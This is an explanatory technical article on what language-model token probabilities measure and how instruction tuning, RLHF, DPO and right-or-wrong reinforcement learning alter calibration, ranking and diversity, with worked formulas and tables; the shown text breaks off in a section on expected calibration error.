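# What token probabilities measure after RLHF and instruction tuning

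## Token probabilities as measurements, and how a chat model is made

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Researchers also use the probabilities as measurements. They take the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it, the probability of a sentence as a sign that the sentence is plausible or grammatical, and the improbability of a word as a predictor of how long people take to read it.

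Researchers validated most of these readings by checking them against an independent measure of the same thing. They did this on base models, which learn only to predict the next token of text. The chat models people now use have also gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training changes the probabilities, so a reading that worked on the base model may not work on the chat model made from it.

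### From logits to surprisal

The network's last layer outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is".

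| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 54.6 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Sydney | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 | −1.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | −3.36 |
| a | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | −4.36 |

Surprisal is the log probability with its sign reversed. "Sydney" has a surprisal of 1.36 in natural-log units (nats), or 1.96 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

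The log-odds of two candidate answers is the difference between their log probabilities. For "Canberra" against "Sydney" it is exactly 1, the same as the difference between their logits, because both probabilities share a denominator that cancels. The log-odds therefore does not depend on the other tokens, which is convenient but can mislead. If the logit of "a" rose to 10, the two cities would hold about 0.3% of the probability between them, but their log-odds would still be 1. Careful studies therefore also report the answer mass, the total probability on the words they compare. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base and post-trained models by the log-odds of two answer words and excluded conditions with an answer mass below 30% from the statistical comparisons.

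The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. Its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so every extra word makes a sentence less probable.

### What researchers read off the probabilities

A readout is a rule that turns token probabilities into a measurement of something, its target. The case for reading base models this way comes from their training objective, cross-entropy, which is the average surprisal of the token that came next. If one word follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities q and 1 − q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probabilities toward the frequencies of text, and where those frequencies correlate with plausibility, grammar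 or correctness, the probabilities should too.

Confidence is the readout with the most direct argument behind it. Given a multiple-choice question, a researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D as the model's confidence in each option. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that one can also score the full text of each option, which is harder because it may run to several tokens. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why these probabilities might be calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. If a base model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, simply lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, so training should already have done this. The argument assumes that training finds such simple improvements, which is a fairly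 weak assumption because the model need not be optimal in any wider sense.

A free-text answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so no single token's probability measures the model's confidence in it. For these answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

Researchers measure a sentence's plausibility by its log probability. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The raw log probability is a poor guide because rare words and length lower it whatever the sentence describes, and because people tend to write about what is unusual and leave the obvious unsaid. The usual remedy is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only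 in the property being tested. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so length and word frequency don't affect the comparison.

Linguists use the same sum of log probabilities to test a model's knowledge of grammar. A long-standing objection is that a grammatical sentence can be very improbable. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) answer it by splitting the probability of a string into two parts: how likely anyone is to express that message, and how likely a speaker is to express it without an error. The first part can outweigh the second. For example, GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since hardly anyone writes about several moons. If both sentences of a pair carry nearly the same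 message, that part cancels and the remaining difference reflects grammar. Researchers can instead use a prompted judgement, asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, but Hu and colleagues object that a correct reply also requires the model to have learned what "grammatical" means.

Psycholinguists use the surprisal of a single word to predict how difficult it is to read. They have long held that readers anticipate upcoming words and slow down at unexpected ones. A base model's surprisal estimates how unexpected a word is, given the language that people write, and can be compared with reading times or eye movements word by word.

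Survey researchers look at the whole spread of probability over the answers to an opinion question and compare it with the spread of answers in a population. Many people with different views wrote the training text, so a base model that matched its frequencies would divide its probability among the answers roughly as those writers did. (The writers of web text are not a representative sample of anybody, which limits this readout even before any post-training.)

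The last readout comes from inside the network. A model computes an internal state at every token position in each of its several dozen layers, and a final matrix converts the last layer's state into logits. The "logit lens" applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's state to get a distribution over tokens for that layer. It is meant to measure the model's prediction partway through the computation, and some interpretability researchers take it as evidence of what the model internally represents as true. Applying the matrix to earlier layers has some basis in the architecture, because each layer adds its output to a running total, so states from neighbouring layers are at least roughly in the same format.

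Even a base model's token probabilities need careful interpretation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's probability shows how the total is divided among competing tokens, not whether the token is a valid continuation. A small base model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where it makes a true sentence, and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Both values are very small, and the information is in their ratio, about 170 to 1. Nearly all the readouts above likewise depend on comparisons more than on absolute values.

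### How developers turn a base model into an assistant

A recent base model has already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of a fully open model family. Its base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material during midtraining, which deliberately included instructions with answers and worked reasoning. Adding this material raised the average score in every group of base-model tests. Comparing token probabilities before and after post-training therefore understates the effect of assistant-like text on them.

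Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning. The model trains on example requests paired with good responses, using the same loss as in pretraining but computed only on the response tokens. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with more questions about capitals, while an instruction-tuned model answers the question. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Because the loss is the same, the probabilities still move toward frequencies, but now toward the frequencies in a curated collection of assistant replies, many of them written by other models.

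Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces imitation with scoring. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r, so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). In the reinforcement learning step the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty holds the model near its starting point:

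average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In theory, the optimum is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. The frequencies of text affect the objective only through the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any generation during training. It takes pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, compares each one's probability with its probability under the starting model, and minimises

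−log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

where p₀ is the starting model. Only the gap between the two log ratios enters the loss. Both probabilities can fall so long as that of the rejected response falls further, and Lambert describes this as a known effect of the method. The probability that they lose must go to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data.

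Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (often called RLVR, for "verifiable rewards") replaces human preference with a program that returns 1 if the final number is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. This cycle often repeats for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, whereas SFT makes one or two. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, have also removed the KL penalty at this stage to let the model explore. That penalty was the only term that tied the probabilities to the earlier model.

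Developers now combine and order these stages in many ways. Several recipes from 2026 train a set of specialist models, nine for the Chinese model Kimi K3, and then train one final model to match them on text that the final model generates. Readers can therefore infer little from the label "RLHF model" about what has happened to a model's probabilities. Researchers find out which stage had which effect mainly by studying models with public checkpoints after every stage, such as Olmo 3.

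All the stages share the chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. The template complicates comparisons of token probabilities between models. A post-trained model normally works inside its template and a base model has none, so comparing each in its natural format mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. To isolate the effect of training, Laubrock gave both models the same plain prompt and reported the results with the template separately. The special tokens can also attract probability. When Ettinger and colleagues included them in trial midtraining runs, the resulting models emitted them constantly, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the special tokens, the score was 46.02. The drop to 0 was mostly due to problems parsing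 the answers, and the models' mathematical ability was largely intact.

### How a readout fails

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even where accuracy improves. The resulting probabilities may be correctable, or they may be useless as measurements, depending on how the training changed them.

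This example uses four statements and an invented readout for truth, the log-odds of "true" over "false". A value above zero counts as "true". The columns show the base model and three possible results of post-training.

| Statement | Base model | Change of scale | Threshold shift | Change of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway (true) | 2.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Tartu is in Estonia (true) | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
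| Varna is in Romania (false) | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.0 |
| Oslo is in Peru (false) | −2.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| Correct verdicts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| AUC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The change of scale multiplies every reading by three. The new numbers are wrong as measures of confidence, because the model now gives Tartu 82% instead of 62%, counting only the two answer words. Dividing by three restores the old values. The threshold shift subtracts three from every reading, so the model classifies every statement as false. Both true statements still score higher than both false ones, however, and moving the cut-off from zero to −3 restores every correct verdict. The last column has the same four numbers as the first, assigned to different statements, so their average and spread are unchanged. No rescaling or new cut-off can separate true from false here, because the readings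 no longer reflect which statements are true.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) distinguishes the repairable case from the hopeless one, which accuracy cannot do here because both columns show two correct verdicts out of four. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item with the property gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen item without it, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect order and 0.5 means none. In the last column, each true statement has a higher reading than one false statement and a lower reading than the other, so the AUC is 0.5. Multiplying all readings by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change their order, so AUC measures sensitivity, which is how well a readout orders items, regardless of the threshold. Calibration does depend on the scale and is measured by expected calibration error. As Laubrock argues, a general leaning toward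 one answer moves all items alike and cannot push the AUC below chance, so a value reliably under 0.5 means that the readout orders the items backwards.

An AUC depends on the set of items used to compute it. When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five collections, no measure of sentence probability they tried had an AUC above 0.75. The same base models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs, in which the two sentences have nearly the same message.

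The choice of items also matters for threshold shifts, because post-training may shift some readings more than others. If it lowered only the Oslo readings by three, the true Oslo statement would drop to −1, below the false claim about Varna, and the AUC over the four statements would fall to 0.75. Between the two Oslo statements, the true one would still rank above the false one.

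## Theory: what each training objective makes the probabilities mean

Whether post-training rescales, shifts or reorders a readout depends on the training objective. For each common objective, one can derive the distribution that scores best, which shows what a probability would mean if training worked perfectly. Real training misses this optimum, sometimes by a wide margin, but the derivations show which changes to look for.

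### Cross-entropy and honest frequencies

Cross-entropy is lowest at the true frequencies however many words can follow a context. To see why, let those frequencies be p₁, p₂ and so on, and let the model's probabilities be q₁, q₂ and so on. The average loss splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. The second is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Overstating a probability therefore raises the average loss. If a word follows 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 nats when the model gives it a probability of 0.7, 0.76 nats at 0.9 and 1.39 nats at 0.99. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) derives calibration from this identity, provided the training data represent the task.

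*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) points out that in supervised fine-tuning, the same loss strongly penalises a model for dropping a kind of response that occurs in the demonstrations, because ln(p/q) grows without limit as the model's probability q approaches zero.

The demonstrations also carry their writers' habits into the probabilities. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, work out the optimum for a demonstrator who knows which class of answer is right and chooses the wording out of habit. If the context supports class k with probability b(k), the best prediction for a word a is

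π(a) = Σ b(k) · p_demo(a | k)

where p_demo is the demonstrator's habit. Suppose that the evidence in a question supports an affirmative answer with probability 0.7, and that the demonstrator writes "Yes" nine times in ten and "Correct" otherwise. The optimum then puts 0.63 on "Yes" and 0.07 on "Correct". Their total of 0.7 is honest confidence. The split between them comes entirely from the demonstrator, and the base model's own preference between the two words has no influence on it. Confidence in an answer could therefore survive perfect fine-tuning, while any readout that depends on the choice among equally good wordings would measure the habits of whoever wrote the data.

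### The user's words go untrained

The fine-tuning loss usually covers only the response, so it doesn't directly train the model to predict the user's request. But the model uses the same weights to predict both, so training on responses also changes the probabilities it assigns to requests.

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) used training examples from Tülu-v2, a mixture of instruction data, to compute the average log probability per token of each prompt, and of each response given its prompt, before and after tuning. The base models already gave prompts lower values than responses. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of values for responses, except in Mistral-7B, and lowered the values for prompts further. When prompt tokens were instead given some weight in the loss, the values for prompts rose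 and lined up with those for responses in the Gemma and Llama models. Mistral-7B performed best with a prompt weight of zero, and in that setting its values for prompts hardly changed.

Reinforcement learning and DPO do not train the user's tokens either, because their objectives contain only the probabilities of responses given a prompt. This affects measurements of plausibility, grammar and reading difficulty that use bare test sentences. A bare test sentence doesn't follow a user's request, so it resembles a prompt more than a response, and its probability drifts because no term in the objective constrains it. The prompts in Tülu-v2 are requests and questions, so it remains unclear how far a linguist's test sentences drift. If the probabilities of both sentences in a minimal pair fell equally, the change would cancel in the comparison, but nothing in the objective makes the falls equal.

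### The optimum of reward with a penalty

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability of a whole response y in the new model, π_ref(y) its probability in the starting model, also known as the reference model, and r(y) its reward. Written out, the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

and the probabilities must sum to 1. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

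r(y) − β ln π(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every response, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(y) yields

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. As GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, Z cancels when one compares two responses:

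ln[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

The new log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. DPO has the same optimum if raters' choices follow the formula used to fit reward models.

The effect on a readout depends on how the reward difference varies from item to item. Suppose a plausibility test has two items, each with two candidate responses. Counting only those two candidates, the base model gives the more plausible response a probability of 0.60 in item A and 0.55 in item B. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that the more plausible response's reward is higher than the other's by 1 point in item A and 2 points in item B. In item A, the log-odds start at ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and rise by 1/0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.917. In item B, they start at 0.20 and rise by 4, which gives 0.985, so item B now ranks above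 item A.

| Change | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Reward difference of 1 in both items | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Reward differences of 1 and 2 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| Base probabilities squared and renormalised | 0.69 | 0.60 |

If the reward difference is the same in every item, the threshold shifts but the order of the items stays the same. The order of A and B reverses when the reward difference in item B exceeds that in item A by more than 0.10, which is β times the gap between their original log-odds. This margin shrinks in proportion to β. If reward differences reflect politeness, length or caution, they add noise to the probabilities as a measure of plausibility, and the noise grows as β shrinks. Rewards that follow plausibility could improve the order.

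GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with two good regions of output. One had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 in the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of about −5.95. The two should become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained distribution favoured the region that was more likely in the reference model at β = 0.15, and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

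### From whole responses to single tokens

The formula holds for whole responses, while most readouts use the probability of a single token. To find that, one adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with the token t:

π(t) = π_ref(t) · E[exp(r/β) | t] / Z

The expectation averages over the continuations that the reference model would generate after t. This matches an older result in reinforcement learning, which *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) restates. With an entropy bonus, the optimal probability of a single action depends exponentially on a "soft" value that includes future rewards.

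Averaging exponentials gives extra weight to the best continuations. Suppose the reference model opens half its responses with "Yes" and half with "No". After "Yes", half of the continuations get a reward of 1 and half get 0. After "No", every continuation gets 0.5. Both openings have the same average reward, but the optimum gives "Yes" a probability of 61% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.1. This happens because training also improves what follows "Yes", which raises the expected reward of opening with it above the original average. First-token probabilities from a model trained this way therefore partly measure the scores of the best responses that begin with each token. The simple formula for log-odds applies directly only if the response ends with the first token.

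### When raters favour typical text

A reward can also change the probabilities while keeping their order. *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting method to undo the effect, starts from psychological evidence that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. It models the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

plus noise, where r_true is the actual quality of the response and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. Putting this into the optimum gives

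π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among responses of equal quality, post-training only sharpens the reference distribution, raising it to a power greater than one. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and item A in the table goes from 0.60 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, while item B goes from 0.55 to 0.60. Raising probabilities to a power multiplies every log-odds by the same number, which worsens calibration but leaves AUC unchanged. This changes a readout far less than reward differences that vary by item, but it can drastically reduce the variety of the output, because a large exponent puts almost all the probability on the single most typical response.

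The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tests whether the response with the higher log probability per token also has the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α is 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base model of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the base model of GLM 4.5, which suggests that raters favour typical text. These estimates don't determine the exponent for any actual model, because they use log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. Responses with equal correctness ratings can also differ in other aspects of quality, and raters may have preferred the more typical response because it was clearer.

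### Why a right-or-wrong reward is indifferent to confidence

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, no term in the objective compares a probability with how often the model is right. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that, on all the evidence the model can use, answer A is right with probability 0.7. A model that gives answer A with probability q earns an average reward of

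0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward rises linearly with q and is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy is optimized at q = 0.7 in the same situation. A right answer receives 1 point whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%, and a wrong answer is penalized no more when the model gave it a probability near 100% than when it gave it a lower one.

A KL penalty moderates the overconfidence without removing it. If the reference model is calibrated and A is right with probability p, the optimal log-odds are

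ln[p/(1 − p)] + (2p − 1)/β

The second term always moves the probability away from even odds. At β = 0.1, a starting probability of p = 0.7 becomes 0.992, and p = 0.55 becomes 0.77. Both terms increase with p, so the questions stay in the same order of probability. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore ruin calibration while preserving sensitivity, at least when each question has two possible answers, the starting model is calibrated and β stays the same.

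Xie and colleagues make a related argument about PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods. Both weight each update by the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than a typical attempt. Tokens with even a slight advantage gain probability at every update, so over many updates their probabilities approach 1. For the model to be calibrated, those probabilities would have to stop rising at a level that reflects the size of the advantage, but nothing in the update makes them stop there.

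Xie and colleagues point out that DPO uses maximum likelihood to fit the probability that raters prefer one response to another. If 60% of raters prefer response 1, the fitted reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. At β = 0.1 this adds 4.05 to the log-odds of response 1 over response 2, so two responses that started out equally likely end at 98% and 2%. The 60% can still be recovered from the ratio of new to old probabilities, but not from the new probabilities alone. The log-ratio readout among the corrections uses this ratio.

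### Designed to collapse, with every option still possible

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is designed to collapse, while Juneja and colleagues conclude that it cannot collapse, though both start from the same correct formula for the optimum.

The argument for collapse has two parts. When rewards differ, a small β turns a small difference in reward into a huge difference in probability. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the higher-reward response ends up e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, which is more than 10⁴³. When rewards are equal, as among correct solutions to a mathematics problem, the ratio between responses stays the same as in the reference model at any β, so a correct solution that was a thousand times rarer than another remains so. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as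 diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and by that standard the optimum often fails even with perfect training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the claim to common settings in the abstract of its 2026 conference version, and says that the mass "tends" to concentrate on a single high-reward region.

Juneja and colleagues prove in one line that every response the reference model could produce remains possible. If π_ref(y) is above zero, then π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is too, because an exponential is never zero. They say this avoids mode collapse, but the proof still allows a response's probability to fall to a value such as 10⁻⁴³, which is zero in practice. They also note that the optimum concentrates on the best-rewarded responses as the penalty weakens, so the two results do not conflict.

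The distinction matters more for measurement than for generation. No one will ever sample a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, so a sample-based measure would estimate its probability as zero. But its log probability is finite and may still carry information about the base model. For example, two such responses with equal rewards would have the same log-odds relative to each other as in the base model.

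*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) instead attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence that right-or-wrong training implicitly minimises. This "reverse" KL heavily penalises a model for putting probability where the target has almost none, but penalises it only lightly for leaving out part of the target, so the model may settle on a few likely regions. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the family of distributions is too simple to fit the target. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks must either cover one or spread over both. A flexible model can fit both peaks under either direction of KL, so any loss of variety then comes from the target itself. Their argument is sound for the optimum, but during a finite training run the model may still leave out part of the target before it gets there.

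Methods that restore lost variety may not fix readouts. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that all responses above a quality threshold become equally likely at the optimum. This would restore variety, but it would also erase the base model's relative probabilities among good responses, which several readouts depend on.

### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

The formulas so far describe only the model's outputs. Inside the network, a base model may represent distinctions that don't affect the reward, such as which of two equally correct words better suits the context. In October 2026, Li and colleagues studied what happens to such distinctions and separated three outcomes. An erased distinction is gone from the network's activations. A rerouted one is still there but no longer affects the model's choices. A rescaled one is still there and still affects choices, but accounts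 for a smaller share of the activations' variance.

Telling these apart requires a case in which the correct answer is known exactly. The experiment used four-layer transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, an artificial process that moves at random among hidden states and emits visible symbols. For such a process, one can compute the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The trained networks represented this belief state in their activations. The hidden state had two parts, and the reward depended on only one of them. At marked positions the model had to name a symbol, and every symbol in the right class earned the same reward. The base model's preference among symbols in a class depended on the part that did not affect the reward.

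Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations to see whether the ignored information remained. They also swapped histories that differed only in that information to see whether it still affected choices. The table gives the results as fractions of the base model's values. Decodability refers to the share of the ignored information that helps predict the next symbol.

| Training | Decodable | Effect on choices | Share of variance | Outcome |
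|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with penalty, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | Mildly rescaled |
| Reward with penalty, β = 0.04, and DPO | 0.98–1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 | Rescaled |
| Reward without penalty | 0.97 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 | Rerouted |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 | Rerouted |

As the formula predicts, the result depended on the penalty. With β at 0.04 or more, a plot of the new log-odds between equally rewarded symbols against the old ones had a slope between 0.93 and 1.02. Supervised fine-tuning and penalised reinforcement learning at β = 1 reached almost the same reward, 0.69, so how well each learned the task does not explain their different effects on choices. Their effects differ because penalised reinforcement learning keeps the base model's relative probabilities among equally good answers, while supervised fine-tuning learns the demonstrator's.

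Li and colleagues observed erasure only under extreme conditions, with ten times as many training steps and strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight that the objective does not maintain. Under these conditions, some information that neither the reward nor next-symbol prediction required fell to between 0.001 and 0.012 of its original decodability.

They then repeated the experiment in two pretrained language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, which read a stream of letters from the same process. With a penalty, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters first overshot and then returned to the base model's values. Without one, they grew to ten or twenty times their original size and stayed there. The small transformers had changed in the opposite direction without a penalty, with each class collapsing onto one symbol almost regardless of context. A readout could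 still work after a tenfold growth in log-odds, because that is a change of scale. Collapse is more serious, although the slope remained positive in the small transformers (0.43 with GRPO), so some of the original order may remain.

Li and colleagues can't explain why the two kinds of model move in opposite directions. They also compared three pairs of released Qwen checkpoints, base and post-trained, and found the belief state about as decodable after post-training as before. All of these experiments use synthetic sequences and a single choice at a time, and nobody has measured how large the effects are in ordinary post-training. The experiments do show that a change in a model's output probabilities is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying information.

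### Where real training departs from the optimum

Li and colleagues note that most current recipes for right-or-wrong rewards set β to zero, while earlier ones used 0.04 and 0.001. In their small transformers, GRPO switched from preserving the base model's log-odds to collapsing somewhere between β = 0.02 and β = 0.003, so the earlier values fall on either side of that range. When β is zero, the optimum is no longer unique, because any distribution over right answers earns full reward. Which distribution the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

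*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses that course in an idealised case. It shows that the log ratio of two responses changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is a response's current probability and a is its advantage over the current average reward. If two right answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the other 0.5, both right answers have an advantage of 0.5. Their updates are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ratio shifts further towards the more probable one, although it is no better. The paper concludes that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes it.

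That conclusion is too strong for training with a penalty, since the penalised optimum preserves the ratio between the probabilities of tied answers, and the penalised runs of Li and colleagues returned to that ratio. Even without a penalty, the gap widens more and more slowly as wrong answers disappear, because the right answers' advantage over the average shrinks toward zero. The likelier answer also does not always become dominant. In the small transformers, the symbol that did so matched the base model's average preference in only five of nine cases. Repeated runs from the same pretrained network nearly always ended on the same symbol, so the outcome was largely fixed before post-training began. The idealised analysis also omits the fact that contexts share parameters in a real network, so an update for one context shifts the others.

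Developers who use a KL penalty may not be implementing the one they intend. Computing the KL divergence over all possible responses is infeasible, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common ways to do this and found that only one gives the right gradient on average when a model trains on its own fresh samples. Another has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the model, whatever the value of β. The version that GRPO made popular also has a biased gradient and does not optimise the intended objective. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that it may in effect penalise the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The optimal model under that penalty still preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses, but the change in log-odds no longer equals the reward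 difference divided by β. Li and colleagues calculated the KL exactly in their GRPO runs, so their results don't show what the usual estimate would have done.

GRPO also departs from the formula by normalizing rewards. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, the gap in normalized reward between a right and a wrong response then depends on how hard the prompt is. It is about 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 3.3 when it succeeds nine times in ten. Li and colleagues prove that the division doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses at the optimum. Across prompts, however, it turns the same rewards into different gaps, and unequal gaps reversed the order of items A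 and B.

Training may also stop too early. At β = 0.04, the log-odds in the Qwen models overshot six- to ninefold. Li and colleagues continued only one run, and its log-odds took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return to the base model's values. A shorter run would have ended with greatly inflated log-odds despite the penalty.

Finally, the reference model is often a fine-tuned model rather than the base model, because reinforcement learning usually starts from one. Even a perfect penalty would then preserve the preferences produced by supervised fine-tuning, not those of the base model. The objective also covers only the prompts used in training. Plausibility and grammar tests use text that probably wasn't among those prompts, so the probabilities the model assigns to it depend on how the network generalises, which none of these formulas describe.

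## Tests of confidence against accuracy in base and post-trained models

Confidence is the easiest readout to validate because researchers can mark test answers right or wrong. In theory, right-or-wrong rewards should push probabilities toward 1, while supervised fine-tuning can keep them calibrated. These predictions don't establish whether wrong answers still tend to get lower probabilities than right ones, and most papers measure only calibration.

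### Expected calibration error

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and they average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers. Here is an invented model that answered 100 questions:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
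|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.13. Since confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, this equals the model's average confidence, 0.81, minus its accuracy, 0.68. It follows from the definition that a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and that a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Both facts help in reading published tables.

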